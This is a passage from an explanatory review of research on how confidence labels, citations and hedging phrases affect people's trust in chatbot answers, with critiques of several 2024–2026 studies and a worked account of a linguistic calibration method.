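Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. The type of display no longer had a significant effect, while correctness accounted for almost half of the variation in trust. This is expected, because a confidence label or a source helps people guess whether an answer is right, and they don't need to guess once they know. In ordinary use, readers often never find out, so the label or source continues to affect their trust.

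Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer turned out to be right and fell by 1.42 when it turned out to be wrong. Across all answers, it fell by an average of 0.57 after a high-confidence display and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that people punish confident errors especially harshly, and suggest that chatbots should err towards stating low confidence. But high confidence had made people more favourable at the start, so some of the extra fall may just be the loss of that boost. Understating confidence will also lead readers who take the figures seriously to reject more right answers.

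People were more sceptical of the medical answers whichever display they saw. Warren and colleagues write that confidence displays seemed to work less well for medical questions, but they found no significant difference between topics in how high or low confidence affected perceived accuracy. Each topic had only one question, so it is also hard to tell whether any difference comes from medicine in general or from this question about labetalol.

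### When people have to decide

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. They seem to have done better because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some.

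Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject correct ones more often.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which adding sources tended to make people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. According to Warren and colleagues, people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the system. But some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible just because it had sources.

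### Which explanation helps most?

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, compared three kinds of explanation. They showed people two answers to the same question, one designed to be better, and asked which they trusted more. The better answers came from relevant passages that covered the question well. The worse ones came from the model's memory or covered only one aspect of the topic. The researchers then added an explanation to both answers and asked again.

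People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, the explanation led people to switch from the worse answer to the better one.

| Explanation | What it showed | Reversals per 100 comparisons | When it seemed to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source attribution | The passages behind the answer, or a notice that it had no traceable origin | 23 | On factual questions, but not on matters of opinion |
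| Factual grounding | A passage linked to each statement, or a notice that readers couldn't check the statements | 27 | On factual questions with a lot of detail, such as how other frauds compare with Ponzi schemes |
| Information coverage | Whether the answer covered several aspects, and a topic it might have missed | 19 | When the missing topic mattered to the question |

These numbers aren't enough to rank the explanations. Each explanation had its own ten questions, and those for coverage were often about opinions, such as the best Marvel film. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 60% of the judgments. The paper is also inconsistent about which explanation had the strongest effect. It is source attribution in the introduction but grounding in the results.

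The explanations also made the choice easy, because they were always truthful and stated what was wrong with the weaker answer. For source attribution and grounding, the defect was that the answer had no sources, which doesn't make it false. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a clear warning about missing sources, but not that the warning helps them find the truth. Even with the warning, they failed to choose the better answer in 135 of the 300 comparisons. Their comments suggest this was because they often preferred an answer that was clearer, gave specific examples or offered practical advice.

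### Do people check the sources?

Readers can use a citation to check an answer only if they look at the citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded how often readers did so. About 300 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. For some people, the citations were relevant links from a Google search, and for others they were random links from other people's questions.

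Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without them, and five citations did no better than one. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust. However, the main text directly compares uncited answers only with answers whose random citations people checked. Those answers scored 7.55 and uncited answers scored 7.73, which was not a significant difference. Random citations also earned less trust than relevant ones. So irrelevant links can apparently make an answer more convincing, but probably not to people who check them.

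In Ding and colleagues' study, people checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. Checking meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. People who checked trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. The study didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

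#### What people say they do

In surveys, people report more clicking. The Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, had Ipsos survey 1,000 people in the UK. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode. The survey measured what people said they would do, although The Brussels Times reported the 26% as the share of users who click.

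The AOP has an interest in the matter because its members lose visitors when readers stop at the AI answer. Reeves uses the results to argue that AI companies depend on publishers. This is a reason to compare the figures with other surveys, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 9% of people in 27 countries and territories use chatbots for news, and 4% say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. So roughly 44% of those who use chatbots for news say they click through this often, though GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, puts the share at 42%. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember their clicks or give the answer that sounds best. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news.

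#### Trusting the name instead of reading the page

Readers can trust an answer because of the source it cites, without checking that source. In *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026), Reeves reports that more than 90% of people trusted an AI answer if they completely trusted the source it cited. This fell to about 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted, and to about 10% for one they completely distrusted. Around a third of those who completely trusted the source said they would not click through to it.

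Trusting an answer because it cites a reputable source is reasonable if the source supports the claim, but a reader can't tell that from the source's name. A reader who trusted the publisher of the book cited for the false claim about Obama, and checked no further, would have accepted the error. A vetted library could make this problem worse, because every source in it is reputable.

Showing the source's relevant sentence next to a claim makes the claim easier to check. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred this to a bare link, and wanted the sentence to open within the answer instead of in a separate window.

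Confidence figures can also help readers decide what to check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a reader can check 100 answers and always spots an error. Checking at random would find about 10 errors. If the system marks 200 answers as doubtful and 60 of these are wrong, checking 100 of the doubtful ones would find about 30. One interviewee described using confidence to decide "how much research I should put in myself".

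### Putting a probability into words

Many systems express doubt with words such as "probably", but an operator can't simply rely on these words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 question sets. They measured a model's confidence in a statement by how rarely its repeated answers contradicted that statement. They then averaged this confidence for each phrase and used the average to predict the model's confidence the next time it used the phrase. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on questions from the same set but 0.26 on other sets. "Probably" can therefore reflect different levels of confidence in answers about history and medicine.

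Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use a separate step to choose the words that express confidence. Readers interpret the same phrase differently, so the method represents their interpretations with a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average interpretation is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a larger sum $\alpha+\beta$ means that readers agree more closely. With $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 3$, readers take a phrase to mean 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With $\alpha = 70$ and $\beta = 30$, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 5 points.

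The method has four steps:

1. It estimates the confidence in an answer, for example from the share of 20 repeated answers that have the same meaning.
2. It corrects the average confidence $\mu$, using past answers that a grader has marked right or wrong.
3. It looks through a prepared list of hedging phrases and picks the five whose readings best match the corrected confidence.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of these phrases, for example as "The bridge probably opened in 1931".

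The correction in step 2 is

$$\ln\frac{\mu'}{1-\mu'} = w \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b$$

where the past answers determine $w$ and $b$. If $w$ is 0.5 and $b$ is −0.3, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.69.

Despite its name, the method retrieves hedging phrases rather than evidence. It can use several kinds of confidence signal, so an operator could probably give it a probability based on how well sources support the answer and how reliable those sources are. Yeh and colleagues didn't test this.

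#### How much the wording improved

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models and three question sets. The table shows how much the ECE of the wording fell when they used agreement among repeated answers as the signal. Each row gives the question set that supplied the past answers for step 2.

| Past answers from | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
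| MMLU | 49.8% | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30.1% | 58.7% | 49.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 62.3% | 56.9% | 45.0% |

These are relative reductions, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.17 would count as a reduction of about 58%. The method also did better than telling the model to hedge when unsure. It helped on other question sets too, although the gains were sometimes much smaller.

Yeh and colleagues also report reductions of up to 66% in a measure of how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right. It compares the distribution of readings before and after this news:

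$$\text{surprise} = (\alpha+\beta)\; \mathrm{KL}(\text{after} \,\|\, \text{before})$$

Surprise is calculated as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and lower surprise is meant to be better. But overly cautious wording scores better than accurate wording. Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being right and $\alpha+\beta$ is 10. Wording that readers take to mean 90% has an expected surprise of 0.42, while wording that they take to mean 75% has 0.28. The ECE results are therefore better evidence that the method works.

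#### Who the readers were

In these tests, three small language models stood in for readers and scored how confident each answer sounded. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' scores with human judgments on a separate benchmark, but the main results don't show how people would read the rewritten answers or whether the answers would help them make better decisions.

Even these three models could differ widely. Yeh and colleagues picked out groups of answers with especially high or low agreement. The averages they report imply a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in the group with the most agreement and about 34 in the groups with the least. Earlier research cited by Warren and colleagues found that people also differ greatly in what they take "very confident" to mean. Even official scales define "likely" differently.

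Adding a number leaves less room for interpretation, and most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels. But they disagreed about what a percentage measures, so the answer should also say what its percentage measures. The answer about the bridge could read, "The bridge probably opened in 1931 (about an 83% chance that this year is right)."
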